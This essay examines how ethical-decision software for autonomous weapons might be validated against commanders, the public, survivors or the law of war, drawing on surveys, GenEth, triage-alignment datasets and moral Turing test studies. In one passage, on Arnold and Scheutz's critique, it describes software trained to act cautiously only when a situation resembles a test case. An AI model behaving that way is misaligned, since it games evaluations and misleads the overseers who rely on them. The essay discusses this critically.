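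Nearly all of the experts thought the law gives every civilian life the same weight, but several said commanders are more reluctant to attack when they expect to harm children. An officer's verdict can therefore mix legal and moral judgement. That would be an error in a test of a legal score, but it may be an advantage in a test of a permissibility score.

### GenEth and its panel of ethicists

The most direct attempt to build a machine and test it against expert moral judgement used ethicists instead of commanders. Anderson and Anderson (2014) argue in *GenEth* that autonomous systems should follow explicit principles based on a consensus of ethicists. Their program learns such principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

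Each case offers two actions, and an ethicist rates how far each one satisfies or violates the relevant duties. In the example of a car that can take over from its driver, the duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. If the driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, taking control rates +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone rates −1 and +1. The ethicist prefers taking control, so the program records the difference between the two actions, which is +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

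The program starts with a principle so general that it treats all actions as equally good. It then tightens the principle step by step until it matches every preference the ethicist has stated and none of the reverse preferences. The program learned five conditions from six driving cases, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them. Three of the conditions are that the action does at least one point better on staying in lane, on preventing collisions or on preventing harm. The other two are more complicated.

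To evaluate the results, Anderson and Anderson devised what they call an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. They gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. All five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

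The 88 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds. The program had learned from about 60 per cent of the dilemmas, so its matches on those partly reflect its training. One of the judges was the project's own ethicist, who matched the program on all 28. Without that judge, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. Since each dilemma has only two actions, a coin toss would match about half the time.

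High agreement can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the car can either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or swerve into an empty lane. Staying in the lane meets the first condition because it does better on lane-keeping, and swerving meets the third because it does better on preventing harm. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so the system treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle based on so few cases doesn't cover every interaction between duties. But none of the test's eight driving questions involved a conflict between lane-keeping and preventing harm to a person, so the ethicists had no chance to object to this result.

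Anderson and Anderson did not include a military domain, and one of their conditions would limit the use of their method there. They hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A weapon that followed this rule could refuse to bomb the refugee camp, but it would have to leave the decision about the convoy beside the hospital to a person if ethicists disagreed about it. They also expected agreement to improve if they reworded the questions to bring out the ethical features. Rewording can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also steer judges towards the features the program already uses.

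### Matching one decision-maker

DARPA's In the Moment programme starts from the premise that experts disagree. It concerns battlefield triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first, often without an agreed right answer. The programme describes a human decision-maker by attributes such as risk aversion, matches an algorithm to that profile, and examines whether people would then delegate decisions to it.

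Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published a dataset for this kind of matching in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. The dataset contains 62 written scenarios covering six attributes. Several of the researchers work at Kitware, which also has an ASIMOV contract.

| Attribute | What someone high in it tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when this seems wasteful | 3 |
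| Fairness | Ignore patients' identity, group and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefer options with a narrower range of outcomes | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stay with current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients with more moral merit | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Try to save the most people | 21 |

Interviews with triage experts helped the team choose the attributes, but cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Whoever wrote a scenario also labelled its answers as high or low in an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The reference judgements are therefore the researchers' views of what a fair or risk-averse person would do. The team designed the scenarios to make these labels obvious.

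Hu and colleagues then told language models which attribute to display and whether to be high or low in it. They sampled five answers under each instruction and combined them in a weighted vote. The best model, a version of Llama 2, matched the labels about half the time with no instruction. With the instruction and the vote, it matched them 83 per cent of the time when the target was high and 86 per cent when it was low.

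Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) later reported in *DecisionFlow* "frequent alignment errors" in the dataset's 62 scenarios, and they revised the set and expanded it to 200. Their best system averaged 79 per cent on the new version, with 90.5 per cent for high targets but only 68 per cent for low ones. A system can also score well on average but poorly on a particular attribute. The best system tested by Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, averaged 83 per cent on the triage scenarios but only 50 per cent on fairness, about what models scored with no target.

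One scenario in *ALIGN* illustrates what these percentages measure. A car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without a target profile, the model selects the thief for treatment first. When instructed to give high priority to moral desert, it selects the other person, citing greater "moral merit". Either choice can count as correct, depending on the profile. A high score shows that a model can imitate a certain kind of decision-maker, but it doesn't show that anyone should decide that way.

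These figures also don't measure delegation, since a medic may be unwilling to hand over a decision to a system that matches the labels. A delegation study would be useful in practice because a commander who doesn't trust a system may refuse to use it. But people can trust a system because it shares their faults. An officer who cares little about civilian deaths might readily delegate to a drone that gives those deaths little weight.

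That problem is more serious for a strike than for triage. A medic is trying to save everyone and must decide whom to treat first, whereas a strike puts lives at risk for military advantage, and the drone can usually hold fire. Wounded soldiers also generally want their medic to succeed, while the patients beside the convoy have no say in whether the enemy commander delegates to a machine. The law also limits which profiles are acceptable. Two medics can reasonably differ in how risk-averse they are, but software shouldn't learn to match a commander's indifference to civilians.

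### The attitudes of American troops in Iraq

How common such attitudes are among soldiers is partly an empirical question. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (Department of Defense, 2008) explains that a US Army team surveyed American troops in Iraq between 28 August and 3 October 2006, at the request of the commander of the multinational force there. The survey, MHAT IV, mainly concerned mental health. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines and was the first MHAT survey to examine ethics, according to the Army's press release, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The Sun Journal reported the answers on dignity and torture, and *U.S. Examines Iraq Battlefield Ethics* (Jelinek, 2007) reported those on killing or wounding civilians.

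| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would report a unit member for killing or wounding an innocent civilian | 55% | 40% |
| Torture should be allowed to save the life of a soldier or marine | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather important information from insurgents | 36% | 39% |

About 10 per cent also said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that the troops who had "these thoughts" did not act on them by mistreating anyone, and credited leadership and training. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent figure in the Army's own press release.

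A score validated against such judges would inherit their faults. Someone who gives little weight to the dignity of civilians may tolerate more deaths in the hospital, and software that reproduced this person's verdicts would get a perfect score. The fault would then affect every drone that runs the software, not just the strikes one officer approves. Using soldiers' judgements as the standard would also undermine one of the main arguments for these weapons, that a machine without fear or anger could behave better than soldiers do, because any such improvement would count as an error.

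However, the survey doesn't show that commanders misjudge strikes. The team questioned troops in general, not the officers who approve air attacks. The published questions covered torture, loyalty to comrades and the treatment of civilians, but not whether a particular attack was proportionate. A marine who wouldn't report a friend might still judge the convoy case soundly.

Senior officers and the Senate treated the troops' answers as a problem to correct. General David Petraeus, then the commander in Iraq, told the troops in an open letter that those who thought torture would make them more effective "would be wrong", as RFE/RL reported. The Senate asked the Pentagon for ways to improve battlefield ethics training. The figures are good evidence that combat experience alone does not qualify someone as a moral judge, but critics of the commander standard need a stronger conclusion than that.

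### Selected judges with time to think

Defenders of expert judgement can reply that testers could select experienced officers instead of using a cross-section of exhausted troops. Testers could then give these officers the full file on a case and let them deliberate for as long as they need.

Some evidence suggests that this would help. Harben reports that soldiers with high levels of anger or combat exposure, or signs of a mental health problem, were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated non-combatants. This correlation doesn't prove that rest would have prevented the abuse, but it fits the idea that stress impairs moral conduct. Several experts at the 2016 meeting made a similar point about sending decisions up the chain of command. Senior commanders have more information, more advisers and more distance from the fighting. They are also less likely to approve a bad strike just because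 their unit has spent weeks tracking the target.

Removing the pressure doesn't make the test unrealistic for a drone, as it might for a human pilot. Courts make allowances for people under fire because they cannot stop to think, but a drone doesn't panic. Its designers can reasonably hold it to the judgement of a calm officer, provided that the officer sees only the information the drone could have had.

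However, time to deliberate is less likely to correct a judge's values. An officer may calmly believe that protecting ten of their own soldiers justifies killing ten patients. This trade-off is the subject of the fourth question on the ICTY committee's list, and officers can still disagree about it after a week of deliberation.

Selecting the judges is also difficult. If testers choose them by rank and training, they will largely get the views that their armed forces teach. According to Gisel, scenario-based training aims to teach soldiers what their own state and military consider reasonable. If testers choose them for good moral judgement, they need a way to recognise it before the panel has met. They can partly avoid this circularity by using undisputed norms. For example, excluding anyone who would permit torture could remove some bad judges without presupposing an answer about the convoy.

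Commanders' real decisions might be a better source than panels. Technologically advanced militaries usually document their targeting assessments, so they may already have records of what commanders thought excessive when they had to answer for the outcome. Some of the experts at the 2016 meeting wanted states to publish these records after a war, while others feared that future enemies would exploit them. Even a complete archive would only show what commanders approved and refused, so testers would still have to decide which decisions were good.

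A carefully selected panel could therefore be useful for clear cases. If the software permitted an attack on the refugee camp and every officer rejected it, the developers would have strong evidence of a fault. For the convoy, the panel may give only a range of answers, since some experts at the meeting had seen different militaries respond to the same scenario in radically different ways. Even a unanimous answer could be wrong, because the officers may share a bias towards the lives of their own troops.

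## The view that the public is the right standard

If officers share a bias towards their own troops, testers could look for judges outside the armed forces. Citizens have a good claim to the role because an army fights in their name and with their taxes, and an officer's authority to order a strike ultimately comes from them. Citizens with no legal training already decide murder trials as jurors once witnesses have explained the evidence, and someone could explain to a panel of citizens what the six trucks are carrying and why it matters.

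Civilians also bear much of the harm. The patients in the hospital have more at stake in the verdict than the engineers who wrote the software or the officer who launched the drone. But this is a reason to consult a different public from the citizens in whose name the drone flies. The patients usually live in another country, and the two groups may disagree about the trucks.

Defenders of the public standard can also appeal to the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that refers to something like public opinion.

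### The Martens Clause

The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause in 1899 to break a deadlock at a peace conference in The Hague, according to a 2018 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic. The great powers wanted a treaty on the rights and duties of occupying armies, while smaller countries thought the proposed rules gave occupied populations too little protection. Under the clause, people would keep some protection in situations the treaty did not mention. In cases that no agreement covers, the modern version in the 1977 treaty gives civilians and combatants the protection of principles derived from established custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of ...".

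Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. On a narrow reading, described in a post on the ICRC's blog (2017), it only confirms that customary law still binds the countries that signed the treaty. On a broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a weapon could be illegal because it conflicts with them. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using humanity and public conscience to settle doubts about what existing rules mean. Human Rights Watch objects to the narrow reading because it makes two of the clause's three terms redundant.

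Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons fail the clause's tests of both humanity and public conscience. It says that a machine feels no compassion and cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes, and that most people in several surveys opposed such weapons, as did many experts and governments. Its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) still applied the clause this way at the United Nations in May 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) report *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) considers whether humanity and public conscience can allow people to cede life-and-death decisions to machines, and concludes that humans must keep control over the use of force. By March 2026, the ICRC (2026) was urging states to adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions.

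Neither organisation treats opinion polls as decisive. The Red Cross calls them a "potential marker" of the public conscience, but also looks for evidence of that conscience in the campaigns that led to earlier weapons bans, where victims, doctors, veterans and religious leaders spoke out. Human Rights Watch counts polls as evidence but thinks that experts' open letters reflect conscience "even better than surveys do", because experts have considered the issue in more depth. This weakens the clause's support for the public standard, because if the opinions that count are those of people who have thought hard about the subject, testers would again have to select their judges, much as they would with officers.

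The political scientist Michael Horowitz raised a different doubt in 2016. Earlier American polls had asked about autonomous weapons without any context. Horowitz ran two survey experiments and found that people became more willing to develop the weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. He concluded that campaigners should be modest about what they claim the public thinks. People may still have been following their consciences, since saving soldiers' lives is a moral reason too, but the result shows that a poll can't establish what conscience requires unless it specifies the circumstances.

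Even a perfect poll would not make the clause a test for individual strikes. The clause applies to cases that treaties do not cover, and the rule of proportionality already covers an attack on trucks beside a hospital. The treaties have no specific rule, however, about machines that select targets. The clause is therefore more relevant to whether the drone should be deployed at all than to whether it should fire at this convoy.

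### Surveys about the weapons

Most surveys about autonomous weapons measure whether people accept the weapons. In 2007, Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin surveyed members of the public, soldiers, policymakers and roboticists online. They found that the more control a lethal robot took over from humans, the less willing people were to accept it.

A much larger study found the same pattern nearly two decades later. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries (the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. The least lethal included analysing satellite images and recommending evacuation routes. The most lethal, a defence system that detects and destroys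 enemy units "without human intervention", got the lowest rating in every country.

That doesn't mean most people rejected it. Its average rating was below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The item also describes a defensive system and doesn't mention civilians, whose presence makes the hospital case difficult.

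Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of approval for such a system was believing that AI benefits society, with a standardised coefficient of 0.74. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had a coefficient of −0.17. The researchers measured belief in AI's benefits partly by asking whether it would help the economy grow and help political parties communicate with voters. These beliefs have nothing to do with whether a strike is permissible, but they could affect how someone rates a strike by a drone. Testers could reduce this problem by not telling people that a machine makes the decision, although people may judge machines and human attackers by different standards.

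Americans were far more hostile in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), which covered 100 uses and treatments of AI, from thanking a chatbot to letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The 589 participants each rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so roughly seventy people rated each one. Letting an AI system decide whether to launch conventional bombs or missiles averaged 1.34, and only the nuclear version scored lower, at 1.31. Of those who rated the conventional version, 97 per cent called it risky, 64 per cent said it reduced accountability and 64 per cent called it unnatural.

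One American sample rated autonomous lethal force on the approving side of the midpoint, while another, using a scale of the same length, rated it close to the minimum. The samples and questions differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap. "Enemy units on the battlefield" suggests attacking soldiers, whereas "bombs or missiles" could fall on anyone.

Neither result would help someone validate an ethical score for a strike. A score has to distinguish the convoy beside the hospital from a convoy in the desert, and people who think machines should never decide to kill will give the same answer to both. If testers used that answer as the reference judgement, a program that always returned "not permitted" would match it. These people might well be right about the weapon, but they haven't said which strikes would be acceptable if a human ordered them. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone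 Strikes* (2022) comes closer. It varies how countries use strikes and under what constraints to test which strikes the public considers morally legitimate, and finds that neither factor explains people's perceptions by itself. But these are still judgements about a pattern of use, and validating the score requires judgements about individual strikes.

### When the public judges a strike

Some experiments do ask the public to choose between particular attacks. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran three in August 2014 with a large representative sample of Americans and summarised them for OpenGlobalRights. Each participant read a mock news story about a Taliban target in an Afghan village and chose between two ways of attacking it. The stories varied one important detail at a time.

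| Experiment | Less deadly option for villagers | Deadlier option for villagers | Share who preferred the deadlier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Small airstrike: 45% chance of success, 20 villagers killed | Large airstrike: 90% chance of success, 500 villagers killed | Nearly two-thirds, even when it deliberately targeted civilians |
| Due care | House-to-house assault: no villagers killed, 5 to 50 American soldiers killed | Artillery: 200 villagers killed, no risk to American troops | About half to save 5 soldiers; nearly three-quarters to save 50 |
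| Proportionality | Small airstrike: 45% chance of success, 20 villagers killed | Large airstrike: 90% chance of success, 200 villagers killed | 44% when success would have little effect on the war |

The answers reflect some moral reasoning. Support for the large airstrike in the proportionality experiment was over 20 per cent lower when the targets were low-ranking Taliban leaders than when they were high-ranking ones, and fewer people chose artillery when it would save fewer soldiers. *Not Just a War Theory*, the journal article on this research, interprets these results as consistent with proportionality and with due care, the principle that soldiers should accept some risk to spare civilians.

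Still, 44 per cent would have killed 180 more villagers for a better chance of hitting people whose deaths would hardly affect the war. Software that refused that strike would disagree with nearly half the public, but its developers would be wrong to treat this as a fault. In the due care experiment, about half the sample preferred killing 200 villagers to losing five soldiers, or forty villagers for each soldier. The distinction experiment is worse for the public standard. Telling people that the large strike would deliberately hit homes, to warn other villages against supporting the Taliban, did not reduce support for it. People were also more willing to choose it when the villagers sympathised with the Taliban, although political sympathies do not make a civilian a lawful target.

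Sagan and Valentino asked which option people preferred, but a score has to reflect what people think is permissible. Someone can prefer the more effective of two strikes while thinking that both are wrong. Respondents also had to choose an attack, whereas the drone can hold fire. A validation study would need to ask people directly whether each option is permissible and let them reject both.

Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, used a different design and reached a more favourable view of the public. In August 2017 they showed 3,000 Americans pairs of attacks in an American war against an invented country, Esor, without mentioning law or morality. They randomly varied the target, the attack's contribution to victory, the number of civilian deaths and how much those civilians were helping Esor's war effort. Because these features varied independently, they could estimate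 how much each one affected people's choices.

Respondents were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an attack on a military target than one on a civilian member of the government. They were 31 points less likely to choose an attack expected to kill at least 2,000 people than one expected to kill at most two, and 20 points more likely to choose one that would contribute crucially to victory than one whose contribution would be insignificant. Their choices did not depend on whether the civilians worked in munitions factories or did nothing for the war. This resembles the legal rule that all civilians deserve equal protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Only 7 per cent of respondents said they knew a lot about what the law of war requires, so most were probably not applying rules they had learned.

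Dill and Schubiger found no clear support for proportionality. They had expected deaths to reduce approval of an attack less when the attack contributed more to victory. Their test may be too strict, because someone who subtracts a fixed amount for each death from the value of an attack is also weighing the two. This person might accept twenty deaths for a crucial target but not for a trivial one, even though each death counts equally in both cases. That could explain why Sagan and Valentino found an effect when they changed the importance of the target.

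### Principle, nationality and advantage

The favourable results come from attacks that put no American soldiers at risk. Dill and Schubiger also asked their respondents to choose between whole strategies for the war, which included American military casualties. Respondents were about 32 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy with 200,000 of these casualties than one with 200. Three million casualties among Esor's civilians reduced support by roughly 20 points, about as much as 20,000 among American troops. This implies a ratio of 150 civilian casualties to one American military casualty, but the figure is only a rough indication. The two scales covered different ranges, to reflect past American wars, and respondents may have reacted partly to how high a number was on its scale.

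The description of a drone strike can easily bring in the lives of respondents' own soldiers, even though the drone has no crew to lose, so these strikes may not belong with the cases that the public judges fairly well. Suppose the trucks are carrying shells that the enemy will fire at the drone operators' own infantry tonight. Testers can't simply leave that fact out, because it is part of the military advantage, but mentioning it may lead respondents to think about their own troops' lives and discount the patients.

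The size of this bias also varies between countries. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) used survey experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel to study how people choose between protecting friendly soldiers and sparing foreign civilians. They tested self-interest, nationalism and beliefs about soldiers' consent to risk as explanations, and found that the last two explained differences between individuals. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own forces first. They were also more nationalistic and less likely to think that their soldiers had consented to risk their lives.

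Part of this difference may be defensible, because a conscript who never agreed to fight arguably has a stronger claim to protection than a volunteer. People can give weight to that lack of consent without favouring their own side. Nationalism is harder to defend, because patients' lives are worth the same whatever their nationality. A raw percentage combines both influences, and a score validated in one country could fail in another for the same strike on the same hospital.

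Testers could remove some of the bias by calling the countries A and B instead of naming them. They could also measure the bias by showing half the respondents a version with the nationalities reversed. If approval of the strike fell from 60 to 20 per cent when the hospital was in the respondents' own country, testers would know how much of the approval depended on nationality.

Hiding the flags would not remove every difference. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* reports six studies in Israel and the United States in which people on the right were consistently more willing than people on the left to accept collateral civilian deaths. This was true for both real and fictitious groups, and whether the civilians who died belonged to a rival group or a strategic partner. Testers would therefore have to choose the political balance of their panel, and a panel that represents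 today's electorate might give a different answer after the next election. However, in four experiments in the United States and Britain, *Civilian casualties and public support for military action* found that higher civilian death tolls always reduced support for using force. That finding could help testers catch software that gets more permissive as expected deaths rise, but it wouldn't tell them how many deaths are too many.

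The evidence on unjust wars is also mixed. In another survey, Sagan and Valentino found that most Americans reject the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have the same moral status, whatever they are fighting for. The philosopher McMahan, in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, called the analysis "revealing and highly important" but did not find the public's views coherent. Dill and Schubiger found that Americans supported attacks less in a war without an imminent threat, yet gave civilian deaths about the same weight in both kinds of war. So people might object to an aggressor's drone hitting the trucks because they object to the invasion. A score that rates only the conduct of the strike would then differ from the public's judgement without being wrong about the hospital.

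### Would deliberation help?

One reply is that these experiments record first reactions. Participants read a short text and answered alone, with no chance to question an expert or hear from someone who disagreed. In *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019), Michael Walzer, the best-known modern theorist of just war, makes a related point about Sagan and Valentino's survey on soldiers. He found the answers disturbing, but suggested that people might answer very differently if the questions prompted them to think about how they would want the other side to behave.

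Sagan and Valentino reply in *On Reciprocity, Revenge, and Replication* (2019) that their critics underestimate how much Americans want revenge and how widely the public accepts attacks on non-combatants by soldiers whose cause seems just. Someone who wants revenge can fully understand how it would feel to be bombed and still want to bomb the enemy, so asking them to imagine the patients' position might not change their verdict.

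Information alone seems to have a limited effect. On OpenGlobalRights, Sagan and Valentino cite research by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace in which arguments that drone strikes broke international law reduced support by 6 to 8 per cent. More than 40 per cent of the public still approved of the strikes, almost twice as many as opposed them. But reading one legal argument is very different from spending a weekend with officers, lawyers and survivors of an airstrike. A panel that spent such a weekend might correct simple errors, such as assuming that villagers who support the enemy are legitimate targets. Its members could still disagree about how many patients' lives a soldier's life is worth, and if they all came from one country, they might convince each other that their own soldiers matter most.

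### Asking the people under attack

Another reply is that these surveys sampled the wrong public. If living with the consequences gives people a claim to judge, people near the target have a stronger claim than voters thousands of miles away. But they might reject every strike, and their judgements would then be useless for distinguishing good software from bad.

Janina Dill's 2019 article suggests otherwise. It drew on 87 interviews in Afghanistan with civilian victims of attacks by the American-led coalition. Those who saw the harm as unintended and necessary tended to describe the attack as more legitimate, and they blamed the coalition less or not at all. Even people who had been injured or bereaved could therefore distinguish between attacks, on grounds that resemble the rules of distinction and precaution. Respondents in the American distinction experiment, who had lost nothing, seemed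 to care less about whether the attacker meant to kill civilians.

The interviews can't supply reference judgements directly. The victims knew how the attacks had turned out, and testers have to rule out hindsight. Victims also had to guess at the attacker's intentions and reasons, and some may have blamed or excused the coalition because of a false rumour. Blame also differs from impermissibility, since a grieving parent may forgive a reckless attack or condemn a careful one.

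Testers could still give survivors of past wars the same files they give to officers and voters, including the drone's sensor data and the value of the trucks. The testers would then have to decide how to combine the answers. If each person had one vote and the panel was proportional to the two populations, a large country could outvote a small one on how many of the small country's patients the large country's drone may kill. Giving each side a veto would protect the patients better, but it would also let an enemy population block lawful strikes on its own army's trucks.

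## The view that law and stated norms are the right standard

Testers compare the software's answers with those of officers, voters or survivors of past wars and count the matches. Some critics think this method is wrong, whichever group the testers ask. They would rather write down the norms that the drone must follow, starting with the law of war, and check its conduct against them. Much of their case concerns the problems with judging a machine by how well it imitates people, which philosophers have discussed since 2000 under the name of the moral Turing test.

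### The moral Turing test

In Turing's original test, a computer passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and J. Zinser proposed in 2000 to limit the questions to morality. They noticed that a machine could fail this version by behaving better than people do. If human officers sometimes overlooked the hospital and the drone's software never did, a judge could identify the software by the absence of that mistake. They therefore also proposed a comparative test, in which the machine passes if the judge finds its answers at least as moral as the person's. This test still requires a judge who can recognise the more moral answer.

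*Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) favours the comparative test because the ordinary one would accept a robot that is as fallible as a human. Some philosophers object that a machine could behave well without moral understanding. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm reply that, for practical purposes, we can observe only outward performance when we judge people too. *Ethical Issues Concerning Lethal Autonomous Robots in Warfare* (Gerdes, 2014) proposed a military version of the test as a starting point for discussing how engineers might program morality into a weapon. Gerdes thought a mix of written principles and learning was promising, but doubted whether software could compute practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires.

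Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, tried both versions. They asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, the same questions and kept its first answers. Five of the acts were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke conventions, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. A sample of 286 American adults compared the two answers for each act on ten qualities, without knowing that a computer had written one of them. The researchers then revealed this and asked which answer was the computer's.

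GPT-4 passed the comparative test. Participants rated its answers as more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, agreed with them more often, and thought their author was a better person. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. But GPT-4 failed the original test, since 80 per cent of participants identified the computer correctly in more than half of the pairs. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that participants recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers. Style may also have helped them, because GPT-4's answers were longer on average (405 characters against 324), and 70 per cent of participants mentioned length as a difference.

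The preference was small but consistent across people. On a scale from −10 (the computer's answer was judged better in all ten pairs) to +10 (the human's was), the median score was −1.4. A typical participant preferred the computer's answer in only one or two more pairs than the human's.

For a weapon, the more important point is that both answers in the example the researchers print in full say the robbery was wrong, and differ only in how they explain it. Participants could prefer GPT-4's explanation without learning whether its verdicts would be any better in a hard case. This matters because the drone outputs only a verdict. Aharoni and colleagues are cautious about their own result, noting that although GPT-4 can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, so can criminal psychopaths. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that such ratings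 describe how people receive a model's output and are not evidence that the model understands morality.

### What is wrong with imitation

Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that no version of the test can fix these problems, because they come from using imitation as the standard. One of their objections is that imitation rewards deception. If the developers of the drone's software know that the officers on the panel dislike strikes near hospitals, they could train it to be cautious whenever a situation resembles a written test case. The panel would then approve of its answers but learn little about what it does on patrol.

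A machine can also give acceptable answers for bad reasons. Recent work on language models suggests this is a practical problem. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements of everyday dilemmas from four models. In 38 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but reversed when the story's point of view changed, though the underlying conflict did not. Someone could describe the attack on the six trucks from the point of view of the infantry they supply or of a nurse in the ward. If the verdict depends on the point of view, a match with the panel on one wording is weak evidence.

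A model can match people's verdicts and still be poor at identifying which facts matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) also tested whether models could identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, and notice when information was missing. In new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. Most vignettes spare the model this task because their writers have already chosen which facts to include. A drone's sensors will detect a hospital along with thousands of other objects, and the system would have to recognize that the hospital matters.

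Arnold and Scheutz's remaining objection is that a machine that imitates people copies their failings, even when it could do better. A drone might be able to check every window of the hospital for movement before it fires, which few pilots could do. If the standard is what a pilot would have decided, the drone gets no credit for that ability. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) provides some newer evidence on this point. It gave models 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Within each company's models, the larger and more capable ones were further from the human answers. A test based on imitation would have to treat this as a decline, but distance from the average American's answers can't show whether the models' moral judgement got worse, got better, or neither.

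Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test* and was still answering objections to it in 2025. A defender can also use most of these objections to design a better test, with varied wording, unfamiliar cases and judges who can ask follow-up questions. The objection about human failings is harder to meet this way, because a machine that passed a better test of imitation would only reproduce those failings more accurately.

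### Checking conduct against stated norms

Arnold and Scheutz want engineers to design transparent systems that represent their norm-based decisions explicitly, so that testers can verify that a system's behaviour follows from its norms. The drone, for example, might record that it detected the hospital, applied the prohibition on damaging it, moved the impact point sixty metres east, and then estimated the remaining harm to patients. If the record showed that the drone never detected the hospital, the drone would fail the test even if it made the right decision.

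This also responds to Gerdes and Øhrstrøm's point about performance. Engineers can inspect some kinds of software to check which rule produced a decision, which nobody can do with a commander. Arkin's governor, with its readable list of constraints, is close to what Arnold and Scheutz have in mind. A large neural network has no such list, so under their proposal a developer who wanted to use one would need to put a readable layer of rules around it, at least for the final decision to fire.

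The proposal doesn't specify which norms to state. The law of war is the obvious candidate, since states have already agreed on it. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe the hope that a machine with the Geneva Conventions programmed into its controls would be morally as well as physically superior to human soldiers. They then use mathematical logic to look for limits to what such a machine could do. The readiness levels that Arkin and colleagues designed also start from the law, with bare legality as level 1.

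How well the law works as a standard for judging a strike depends on which part of it the tester is checking. Distinction comes closest to a rule that anyone can apply. If the drone aims at a hospital that has no military use, it has broken the rule, however useful the result. The tester needs to know what was in the building and where the drone aimed, but doesn't need to judge how many patients' deaths would be justified by destroying a truck.

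Even distinction requires judgement when soldiers and civilians share an object, such as a bridge or a power station. The law treats every object as either civilian or a military objective. Under the 1977 treaty, a bridge is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about a bridge that carries buses all day and one army lorry a week. Testers can therefore mechanically check only the ban on attacking purely civilian objects.

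Proportionality is a different kind of rule because it names two things to compare, expected civilian harm and anticipated military advantage, but gives no common unit or method for weighing them. A tester who knows that the strike on the trucks would probably kill four patients and delay an enemy attack by a day has all the facts the rule mentions, but still can't tell from the rule whether the strike is proportionate. More precise sensors or a better casualty forecast wouldn't help, because neither would show how much harm the delay justifies.

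The law still allows some useful checks on this weighing. If the software permits a strike that would kill ten patients, it should also permit the same strike when it would kill five. If it refuses a strike on trucks full of ammunition, it shouldn't permit one on empty trucks with the same expected harm. The rules on precautions require the attacker to minimise civilian harm, so if two impact points are equally likely to destroy the trucks and equally safe for the attacker's troops, the software should choose the one that endangers fewer patients. Software that fails any of these tests is wrong on every plausible reading of "excessive". Passing them is much weaker evidence that the software is right, because a program that permits a thousand deaths per truck could pass them all.

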